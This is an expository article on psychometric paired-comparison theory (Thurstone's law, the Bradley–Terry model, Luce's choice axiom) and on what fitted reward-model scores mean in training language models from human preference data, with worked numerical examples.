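# Paired-comparison theory from psychometrics and the modelling of human preference data for AI

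## How comparisons between answers become a reward

In a paired comparison, a person considers two things and says which has more of some quality or which they prefer. Psychologists have used this method since the 1920s to measure sensations, attitudes and tastes, which no physical instrument can measure. Since the late 2010s, AI developers have also used it to train language models. People choose between pairs of answers, a statistical model uses their choices to give each answer a single number, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the number is a scalar reward. Psychologists have long asked whether a single number for each option can represent people's choices. The question now matters in practice because a language model trained this way learns about those choices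 only through that number.

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, which a designer normally writes in advance. Hand-written rewards often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. For something like a good explanation, nobody has a formula at all. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's choices between behaviours instead.

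### Collecting the comparisons

A language model might give three answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is one correct sentence: air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B is a long paragraph on wavelengths and scattering that also explains why the sky is not violet. Answer C compares sunlight to balls bouncing through a forest, which a child could follow but a physicist would find imprecise. A person called a rater sees two of these answers side by side and picks the one they think is better.

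Developers ask raters to choose between answers because choosing is easier than writing. Nathan Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook on the method, says that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Some interfaces let raters declare a tie, while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to lean one way. Raters also work from detailed instructions, which partly define what "better" means. Laboratories normally keep these instructions private, but OpenAI published a set in 2022, with pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

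According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each judgment to a chosen answer and a rejected one before fitting a model. The record is then the same whether a rater found B far better than A or barely better. Any information about how much better B is has to come from how often raters choose it.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to extract it is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer a positive strength p. The choice probability, meaning the probability that a rater picks B when the alternative is A, is B's share of the two strengths: p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the form that developers use by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(B)):

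P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here σ, the logistic function, is the link function that converts the difference between two scores into a choice probability, so the log-odds of a choice equal that difference.

Suppose the scores are 1 for B, 0 for A and −0.5 for C. Raters should then choose B over A 73 per cent of the time, A over C 62 per cent of the time, and B over C 82 per cent of the time. The first two score gaps determine the third figure, so it needs no separate data. Three answers form three pairs, but only two gaps can vary independently. With ten answers, nine independent gaps have to account for 45 choice probabilities. Assuming a scalar reward therefore limits which combinations of choice probabilities are possible, and real raters' choices may or may not fit within those limits.

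A reward model is a network that learns to output such scores from comparisons. Developers commonly build one from a trained language model by replacing its last layer with a small component that reads the network's internal state at the end of the answer and returns one number. They then adjust the network to minimise, over all recorded comparisons, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 when a rater chooses B over A and 1.31 when a rater chooses A. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has a size equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. A vote for B therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and a vote for A narrows it with one of size 0.73. At a gap of 1, these effects cancel when B wins 73 per cent of the votes, so training converts how often raters choose B into a distance between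 scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that if only the last layer is adjustable, fitting the model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, their choices don't show whether a good answer about the sky should score higher than a good answer about tax law. Liu and colleagues also note that older uses of the model ranked a fixed collection of items, such as sports teams or products, whereas a reward model has to score newly generated answers that no rater has seen.

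### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is the policy: for a given prompt, a probability distribution over possible answers. In each round of training the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers a little. Left to run freely, this tends to end badly, since the policy can drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy π moves away from a starting policy π₀. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The quantity to maximise is

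expected reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Say the starting policy gives answer A half the time, C 30 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. With τ at 1, training should move it to 44 per cent for B, 41 for A and 15 for C. With τ at 0.25, B takes 95 per cent and C almost vanishes. So the sizes of the gaps count, and not merely the order of the answers; and an answer that raters preferred to A in 73 per cent of comparisons can become nearly the only answer that users see.

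Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves the last formula for the reward. The reward equals τ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for r in the logistic loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues stress, the method still assumes that every answer has a scalar utility and that the Bradley–Terry model links utilities to choices.

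### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. Developers reward correctness directly when a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. For other tasks, the dominant kinds of supervision are pairwise preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer), according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), a data set built to compare the two.

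The laboratories disclose little about their use of comparisons in their own documents. Google's July summary of Gemini's training data (2026) lists human-preference data alongside instruction data and reinforcement-learning data, as Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* did. Google also sells the technique to cloud customers, whom *About preference tuning for Gemini models* invites to supply prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection", and says the later stages of training aim for behaviour in line with a written constitution. OpenAI includes material from users, human trainers and researchers in the training data for GPT-5.6, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning and improvements to its grading. Google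 and Anthropic therefore still use comparisons, though it is unclear how much weight they give them, and OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether it still uses them at all.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models trained on large amounts of human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics, a small set of human annotations and an AI judge. The judge is the policy network itself, trained to evaluate answers as well as write them. DeepSeek no longer fits a Bradley–Terry model to human choices, but reinforcement learning still uses a single score for each answer.

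### Where the method came from

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes such as abilities, attitudes and preferences. Its interest in paired comparison grew out of experiments on the senses, in which people lifted two weights or looked at two grey papers and reported which was heavier or darker. In the weight experiments, the experimenter knew the true weights. In 1927, Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to construct a scale without such physical measurements, so researchers could use the same procedure to scale the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings.

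Thurstone started from the fact that the same observer, given the same pair on another day, may choose differently. In the Thurstone model, each specimen evokes a value that varies between occasions, following a normal distribution around a typical level, and the observer chooses the specimen with the larger value on that occasion. In the simplest version, the values vary independently and by the same amount, and the probability of choosing the first specimen over the second is Φ((S₁ − S₂)/(σ√2)), where S₁ and S₂ are the typical levels, σ here is the standard deviation of each value, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Replacing Φ with the logistic function gives the Bradley–Terry model, up to the unit of the scale.

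A second paper of the same year, Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, applied the idea to moral opinion. Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 criminal offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. If 90 per cent call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A is much further from B in seriousness than B is from C. The same reasoning now determines the gaps between a reward model's scores.

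Such a scale cannot be checked against an outside standard. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit "frankly subjective". The evidence for the scale is internal consistency: a few scale values must reproduce many observed proportions. They mostly did. From the scale, Thurstone expected 83 per cent of the students to rate seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did; the largest errors were 8 or 9 percentage points. The scale contradicted the majority on one pair. In the direct comparison, 56 per cent judged homicide worse than rape, but the scale, which also draws on all the other comparisons, placed rape above homicide. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable. With 266 students, 56 per cent is only about two standard errors from an even split, so a single reversal among 171 pairs proves little.

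### One rater or many

Thurstone's law described the judgments of one person. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone explained that ideally a single observer would judge every pair several hundred times. The 266 students in the study each judged every pair once, and Thurstone called the step from one observer to a group "a weak point in the argument". He thought the step was safe for handwriting as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

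A scalar reward can therefore be read in two ways. Suppose again that B beats A in 73 per cent of comparisons. Every rater may waver, picking B 73 times out of a hundred, or 73 raters out of a hundred may always want the full explanation while the other 27 always want the single sentence. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. Under the first reading, the reward is a model of one rater, a psychological claim that an experimenter could test by asking the same person repeatedly. Under the second, it is a summary of many raters that need not describe anyone's mind, and should be judged by how well it serves its purpose. If training raises B's share to 95 per cent, it filters out noise in the first case but overrides a minority with stable preferences in the second.

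Liu and colleagues observe that the standard loss treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism. A common fix gives each rater a reliability β and sets the probability of choosing B over A to σ(β(r(B) − r(A))), so that careful raters count for more. If β is positive, raters can differ in how consistently they follow the common ranking, but not in the ranking itself. Liu and colleagues think it is harder to decide what to estimate: an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust compromise.

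The single number can fail on either reading. Lambert holds that raters' preferences meet essentially none of the conditions under which theory guarantees a scale, although his lecture argues this from other fields and does not measure it. Raters may choose B over A because it is fuller, A over C because it is more exact, and C over B because it is easier to follow, and no three numbers can reproduce such a cycle. Showing C may also change how raters choose between A and B, a context effect that a fixed score for each answer cannot express. Finally, fullness, exactness and ease are several dimensions of value, but *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (Thurstone, 1929) states the postulate that a measurement "describes only one attribute of the object". A single score therefore has to set a fixed trade-off among these dimensions, which may not hold for every rater or every prompt.

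## What a single scale requires in theory

One number per item can replace a table of choice probabilities only if the probabilities follow certain patterns. A loose pattern is enough to justify a ranking, but the Bradley–Terry model that developers fit to raters' choices requires a much stricter one. The theory begins with three models, from 1927, 1952 and 1959, which are based on different ideas but make almost the same predictions about pairs.

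### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The simplest version of the Thurstone model, in which all values vary independently and by the same amount, is a special case of a more general law. Let S₁ and S₂ again be the typical values of two options. Their fluctuations have standard deviations δ₁ and δ₂, which Thurstone called discriminal dispersions, and these may differ. The fluctuations may also be correlated, with correlation r. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting specimens being compared, which makes r positive. An unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative.

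Since the larger value wins, only the difference between the two values matters. If the values are jointly normal, the difference is normal too, with mean S₁ − S₂ and variance δ₁² + δ₂² − 2rδ₁δ₂. The probability that it is positive is

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(δ₁² + δ₂² − 2rδ₁δ₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An experimenter knows the left-hand side and wants the gap. Thurstone's law is therefore the same equation solved for S₁ − S₂:

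S₁ − S₂ = x · √(δ₁² + δ₂² − 2rδ₁δ₂)

Here x is the value below which the observed proportion of a standard normal distribution lies, so x is 0 for 50 per cent and 1.28 for 90 per cent.

In this form the law has more unknowns than data, because each pair adds one proportion and its own correlation. Thurstone listed five cases that reduce the unknowns. Case I assumes the same correlation for all pairs. With n options there are then 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 proportions, so a solution needs at least five options, which give nine unknowns and ten proportions. Case II applies the same equation to a group of people. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case IV also assumes that the dispersions differ little, which makes the equation linear. Case V instead assumes that the dispersions are all equal, so that S₁ − S₂ = 1.414x in units of the common dispersion. Thurstone recommended Case V only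 for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be more useful, but used Case V for the study of nationality preferences.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens for which assuming equal dispersions would be a mistake. The second specimen fluctuates 1.5 times as much as the first, and the third 1.5 times as much as the second. On the scale, the second lies 1 unit above the first, and the third lies 1.5 units above the second. Observers pick the better specimen 71 per cent of the time in each of these two pairs. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first.

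*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that Case V makes the same predictions with correlated values as with uncorrelated ones if all pairs share the same correlation. A shared fluctuation raises or lowers all the values by the same amount, so it never changes which is largest.

Critics objected more to the assumption of a normal curve than to that of equal dispersions. Thurstone treated normality as a definition. In his view, the scale does not exist before the measurement, and its spacing is whatever makes the fluctuations normal. Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quote the psychologist S. S. Stevens's objection that this was "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", a way of getting equal units out of mere variability.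 But experiments can contradict Case V. Gaps add up, so x for a over c must equal x for a over b plus x for b over c. If a beats b 90 per cent of the time and b beats c 90 per cent of the time, the sum is 2.56, and a should beat c 99.5 per cent of the time.

### Bradley–Terry and Luce's choice axiom

Bradley and Terry's model gives each item a fixed strength instead of a fluctuating value. The odds of a over b are the ratio of their strengths, so odds multiply along a chain. In the same example, odds of 9 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c give odds of 81 to 1 for a over c, a probability of 98.8 per cent.

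In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula from a condition on choices among any number of options. Take a set M and a smaller set M′ inside it that contains a. Luce's choice axiom is

P(a from M) = P(a from M′) · P(some member of M′ from M)

If options a, b and c have strengths of 81, 9 and 1, people choosing among all three take option a 89.0 per cent of the time, b 9.9 per cent and c 1.1 per cent. Of the choices that go to a or b, 90 per cent go to a, the same share as when c is absent. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people violate it in some laboratory experiments. Luce proved that his choice axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive strength and its choice probability is its share of the total strength of the available options. The choice probabilities determine the strengths up to a common factor.

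The axiom is trivially true when applied only to pairs. The only smaller sets inside a pair contain one option each, so the equation reduces to P = P, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*. Testing the axiom requires some choices among three or more options.

Luce noticed that his axiom and Case V give nearly identical predictions for pairs, and Yellott's paper explains how closely the two theories are related. In a more general form of Thurstone's model, the option with the largest value still wins and the fluctuations are independent and identically distributed, but they need not be normal. Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that such a model agrees with Luce's axiom on pairs if and only if the difference between two fluctuations follows the logistic distribution. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley then found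 that the double exponential distribution has this property. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)), and it has a longer tail of high values than of low ones. With this distribution, Thurstone's theory and Luce's axiom give the same predictions for sets of every size.

Yellott asked whether any distribution other than the double exponential would also agree with Luce's model. For choices between pairs, some unusual distributions do, because their differences are also logistic. When people choose from both pairs and triples, only the double exponential does. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot show how values fluctuate in a rater's mind, no matter how many a developer collects or how well Bradley–Terry fits them. Yellott also conjectured that triples would always identify the distribution's shape, for other models as well as Luce's, but later found a counterexample. The counterexample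 does not affect the result about the double exponential.

Yellott also gave a reason to prefer the double exponential. Someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to choose coffee if each drink is replaced with ten identical copies. Among Thurstone's models, only the one with double exponential fluctuations guarantees this for any number of copies, so a weaker condition than Luce's axiom is enough to single it out.

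In practice the choice of curve matters little for pairs. In the running example, Bradley–Terry gives 98.8 per cent for a over c, Case V gives 99.5, and exponential fluctuations, another shape that Yellott considers, give 98.0. Even an experimenter who knew the two 90 per cent figures exactly would need about a thousand comparisons of a with c to put the Bradley–Terry and Case V predictions two standard errors apart. Richard Dawkins published a large body of pair comparisons in 1969, and Yellott reports that all three models fit it very well.

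### From a ranking to a scale of differences

All these models assume much more than a ranking. The table below lists the conditions from weakest to strongest. In each case, people choose a over b, and b over c, at least half the time, and the last two columns show what follows about the choice between a and c. The letter d stands for any fourth option.

| Condition | Requirement | Given 90% and 90% | Given 60% and 80% |
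|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | a beats c at least half the time | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | a beats c more often than the smaller of the two probabilities, or all three are equal | at least 90% | more than 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | a beats c at least as often as the larger of the two | at least 90% | at least 80% |
| Quadruple condition | if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d) | more than 90% | more than 80% |
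| Bradley–Terry product rule | log-odds around every triple sum to zero | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Luce's axiom for larger sets | the odds between two options are the same in every set | 98.8% | 85.7% |

Case V meets the quadruple condition but uses the normal curve instead of the product rule, and predicts 99.5 and 86.3 per cent.

**Weak transitivity** entitles one to a ranking. If it holds, majority choices never form a cycle, and one can line up all the options so that the higher of any two wins at least half the time. It is silent about how often. If a beats b and b beats c 95 per cent of the time, a may still beat c only 51 per cent of the time. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, show that any probabilities of this kind fit the formula

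P(a over b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / s(a,b) )

where u is a score for each option, F is an increasing function and s is a positive number for each pair. The scores then settle only the direction of each choice, since a separate divisor for every pair can stretch or shrink any gap. A developer who knew only that weak transitivity held could pick out the best answer but could not defend the distances between scores.

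**Moderate transitivity** adds the requirement that s behave like a distance, so that the direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b. The score gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c, while the distance between a and c is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. So the ratio of gap to distance for a and c is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that whenever probabilities are moderately transitive, some scores and distances reproduce them.

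Thurstone's general law has this form. The distance is the standard deviation of the difference between two values, √(δ₁² + δ₂² − 2rδ₁δ₂). Because this distance can vary from pair to pair, the general law guarantees only moderate transitivity. Case V is more restrictive because it makes the distance the same for all pairs.

A perceptual experiment shows why that restriction can fail. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time against the one with a similar shape but only 67 per cent of the time against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong transitivity requires the larger rectangle to win at least 85 per cent of the time against either. Thurstone's general law can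 fit all three results with the same gap in size for both shapes, provided the difference between dissimilar shapes fluctuates about 2.4 times as much as the difference between similar ones.

A Bradley–Terry model has no parameter for how hard a pair is to compare. Fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons, it predicts that the larger rectangle wins 78 per cent of the time against the similar shape and 74 per cent against the different one. It also gives the two equal rectangles unequal scores, predicting that the one with the different shape wins 57 per cent of the time. The difficulty of one comparison has made the scores show a difference in size that does not exist. The same error could occur when raters compare a short answer with a long one, or a poem with a list.

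He and Natenzon give similar examples from lottery choices and from female frogs choosing mates. The review they cite found that strong transitivity often fails while the weaker conditions usually hold. A story that theorists credit to the statistician Leonard Savage makes this plausible. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle makes it plainly better than the same bicycle without one, but the child still cannot decide between it and the pony.

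Moderate transitivity is still a demanding condition. For a fixed ranking of the options, He and Natenzon counted the possible orderings of the choice probabilities by size. With three options, moderate transitivity allows two-thirds of the orderings that weak transitivity allows. With five, it allows fewer than one in seventeen.

**Strong transitivity** holds exactly when each option can be given a single score such that P(a over b) depends only on the two scores, rising with the score of a and falling with the score of b, as Tversky and Russo proved. This result, like those below, assumes that no probability is 0 or 1. It does not imply that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

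Four options are enough to show that strong transitivity does not guarantee a scale of differences. Suppose that a beats b 70 per cent of the time, c 75 per cent and d 90 per cent; b beats c 60 per cent and d 80 per cent; and c beats d 60 per cent. Every triple satisfies strong transitivity. On a scale of differences, the gap from a to b must be larger than the gap from c to d, since 70 is more than 60. Adding the gap from b to c to both makes the gap from a to c larger than the gap from b to d. So a should beat c more often than b beats d, but the rates are 75 and 80 per cent.

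**The quadruple condition** forbids this. It comes from rearranging an inequality: if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), then u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Any scale on which larger differences mean higher choice probabilities must satisfy it, whatever the link function. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) reports that Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that the condition is also sufficient when the options are plentiful enough. This means that there is always an option to fill an intermediate choice probability, and that the probabilities depend continuously on one another. The scores are then unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so their differences can be compared in the same way as differences in temperature.

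With a finite set of options, satisfying the quadruple condition no longer ensures that suitable scores exist. Davidson and Marschak explain that one has to check whether the whole list of inequalities has a solution. Even if it does, the inequalities may allow a wide range of scores. For example, if a beats c more often than a beats b, and a beats b more often than b beats c, then with a at 1 and c at 0, b can lie anywhere between 0 and one half. The data give only the order of the gaps between scores, so determining the sizes of the gaps requires a particular link function.

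**The product rule** amounts to choosing the logistic link. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a must sum to zero. In the running example they are 2.20, 2.20 and −4.39, which sum to zero apart from rounding. If a beat c only 95 per cent of the time, the last figure would be −2.94 and the sum 1.45. The Bradley–Terry model would then be wrong, but a difference scale with another link function could still fit, because some difference scale always fits three options that satisfy strong transitivity.

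Luce wrote the rule as an equality between products: P(a,b) · P(b,c) · P(c,a) = P(b,a) · P(c,b) · P(a,c). This means that cycles in the two directions are equally likely. Someone who judged the three pairs in the example independently would produce a cycle about 2 per cent of the time, half in each direction. A few cycles in one rater's choices are therefore not evidence against a scalar reward, but an excess of cycles in one direction would be.

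Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use the sum around each triple to measure the departure from a scale. If every pair has a log-odds value, the table splits in exactly one way into differences between scores and a remainder that runs around cycles. There can be a remainder even when the majorities form no cycle, as with the three rectangles, where the sum is 1.03. Okahara and colleagues warn that when Bradley–Terry is fitted to binary choices, the result is the closest possible scale, but the remainder distorts its scores.

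Luce's axiom adds nothing further for pairs, but it extends the same strengths to choices among three or more answers. Satisfying the product rule on pairs does not by itself justify that extension. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that, in general, the product rule must hold for every closed loop of options, including loops that pass through larger sets. For instance, if a beats d more often than b beats d, then people choosing among a, b and c must choose a more often than b.

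The same result shows which data can test the model. If people compare a with b and b with c, but never a with c, the comparisons form no closed loop, and some set of strengths will fit any two probabilities. A dataset with only one pair of answers per prompt has no loops, so it cannot by itself contradict Bradley–Terry. If a reward model fits such a dataset badly, the reason is that one network has to score the answers to all the prompts. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also prove that if no chain of choices connects two options, the data do not determine their relative strengths.

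### What the distance between two scores measures

Even if a set of choices passes all these tests, the scores have no natural zero, and their unit comes from the noise in the choices. With the double exponential fluctuations that Yellott describes, the difference between two values has a standard deviation of 1.81, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation. If the raters made the same judgments with half as much noise, every gap would double, even though the answers and the raters' opinion of them had not changed.

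The spacing thus measures how consistently people tell options apart. Davidson and Marschak quote an old maxim of psychophysics to this effect: "equally often noticed differences are equal". The spacing does not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. If two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, and raters choose the clean one 99 per cent of the time, the gap between them is 4.6. If two other answers give conflicting medical advice, and raters find the question hard and choose the sounder answer 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.4. A rater might still think the second choice much more important than the first.

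Whether this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers requires only their order, but training a model to maximise expected reward also depends on the differences between scores. In the running example, the Bradley–Terry scores for a, b and c are 4.39, 2.20 and 0. A policy that always gives b has the same expected reward as one that gives a or c with equal probability. Raters who think c dangerous might much prefer the first policy, but a developer can't learn this from comparisons among a, b and c, however many they collect.

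Davidson and Marschak treated this as a separate hypothesis. They considered wagers between two outcomes that a person believes are equally likely. For the scale to serve as an expected utility, the score of such a wager must equal the average of the two outcomes' scores. People should then choose the better outcome over the wager exactly as often as they choose the wager over the worse outcome. An experimenter can test this by offering people the wagers. Ordinary comparisons between two finished answers include no wagers, so expected-reward training relies on this condition without testing it.

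### When everyone agrees

The consistency of a person's choices cannot measure the distance between options when the choices are perfectly consistent. A person will always choose six cents over five, and a large sum of money over nothing. Davidson and Marschak point out that if equal probabilities meant equal differences, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum, which is absurd. The full version of the old maxim exempts differences that people notice "always or never". Davidson and Marschak assumed that no probability is 0 or 1, and they had no version of the theory that worked without this assumption.

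Under Bradley–Terry the gap between two scores is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which grows without limit as P approaches 1. It is 4.6 at 99 per cent, 6.9 at 99.9 per cent and 9.2 at 99.99 per cent, and no finite gap gives 100 per cent. If raters make n comparisons and all choose the same answer, the loss that developers minimise is n · log(1 + exp(−g)) for a gap g. This loss falls as g rises and never reaches a minimum, so each training step widens the gap, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Once the gap is large, ordinary gradient descent on two freely adjustable scores adds only about 0.7 to it each time the number of steps doubles.

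Unanimity of this kind can easily arise by accident. If one rater judges each pair once, the observed proportion for every pair is either 0 or 100 per cent, even when a second rater would have disagreed. If the scores could be adjusted freely, the gap between the two scores in such a pair would grow without limit. In a reward model, the gaps stay finite only because the network has to score similar answers in similar ways, because some judgments conflict, or because developers stop the training or penalise large scores.

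Large gaps are also the hardest to measure. Thurstone warned that a proportion of 99 per cent is a less reliable guide to distance than one of 55 per cent, and gave it less weight. With 266 judgments, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.12 at 55 per cent and 0.62 at 99 per cent. Training can magnify the error. With a KL penalty coefficient τ of 0.25, overestimating a gap by 0.62 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 12.

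*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises Bradley–Terry reward models because their scores are unbounded and hard to interpret, and give no threshold above which an answer is good enough. It instead has the reward model output a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. A fixed scale prevents infinite gaps between scores, but training on comparisons alone still pushes the chosen answer towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. To give the ratings an absolute meaning, the method needs individual answers labelled good, normal or bad.

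## What a fitted score means when raters differ

Training a reward model produces a score for every answer, whether or not the raters' choices meet the conditions for a scale. Disagreement alone can break those conditions, because even when each rater ranks the answers consistently, the majority preferences may be ones that no set of scores can reproduce. A fitted score then reflects how well an answer did in a kind of vote, whose outcome depends on which other answers the raters saw.

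### Consistent raters and a cycle

Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers x, y, z from best to worst, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. Each rater's preferences are transitive, but x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The best Bradley–Terry fit to these votes gives all three answers the same score. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall, which is what equal scores predict. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, while the true split is always 67 to 33.

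With equal scores, the average loss is log 2, or 0.693. With the true probabilities, it would be 0.637. Using a single score therefore raises the loss by 0.057 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Over 100 comparisons the difference adds up to 5.7 nats, so the votes are typically nearly 300 times as likely under the true probabilities as under the fitted ones.

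Raters who chose by tossing coins would produce the same three scores. Training a policy on these scores with a KL penalty would leave it unchanged, and for each answer it gave, there would be another that two-thirds of the raters preferred.

### The choice of pairs

Equal scores are the best fit here only because the raters judged all three pairs equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss can always be written as

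constant + Σ w(a,b) · KL( p(a,b) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b)) )

The sum runs over pairs of answers. The weight w(a,b) is the share of all comparisons that set a against b, p(a,b) is the true choice probability, and KL measures how far the model's prediction for the pair is from the truth. The result follows from collecting the votes for a and the votes for b into one term per pair. That term is the pair's own randomness, which no scores can change, plus the KL distance. Fitting is therefore a projection that finds the closest set of probabilities a scale allows, and the weights determine what counts as close.

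If the Bradley–Terry model is true, every distance can be zero at once, so the weights don't affect the scores. Otherwise the scores are a compromise that depends on the weights. With Condorcet's three groups, if 45 per cent of comparisons are between x and y, 45 per cent between y and z, and only 10 per cent between z and x, the best scores are 0.37 for x, 0 for y and −0.37 for z. The model then predicts that x beats z 68 per cent of the time, although 67 per cent of raters prefer z. If nobody compares x with z at all, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that x beats z 80 per cent of the time. A developer could give any of the three answers the highest score by choosing which pair raters compare least often.

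More data of the same kind does not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choice probabilities with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. But the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points in the first case and only to 6.6 in the second.

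The same paper gives a condition under which a scale must exist. Suppose that, for a given prompt, one process supplies the winning answer and another independently supplies the losing one. The choice probabilities then follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency as a winner to its frequency as a loser. Condorcet's groups fail the condition because when x wins, the loser is y two times out of three, whereas independence would make y and z equally likely. Developers can meet the condition by taking every preferred answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weak one. The score then measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, which may differ from what a rater would think of it. Developers who create a preferred answer by editing the rejected one violate the condition badly.

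Pukdee and colleagues suggest independence between winners and losers as a diagnostic, but a dataset can fail it and still fit a scale. Their converse guarantees only that some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities. For example, if raters follow Bradley–Terry and judge evenly sampled pairs, a weak winner usually means the loser was weak too, so the two are not independent.

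The choice of pairs also affects how well scores carry over to new answers. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Models trained on the two safety datasets were 74 and 75 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent for SHP and 82 per cent for UltraFeedback's own training data. The safety datasets produced larger gaps between scores than SHP, but their comparisons constrained the scores on the test answers much less.

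### Hidden context and the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters judge all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average probability of being chosen over the others. The eighteenth-century voting rule of the same name ranks candidates this way. The result follows from the matching of wins described above. Under the model, an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer that wins more often must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and scores that can vary freely, conditions that a real network only approximates.

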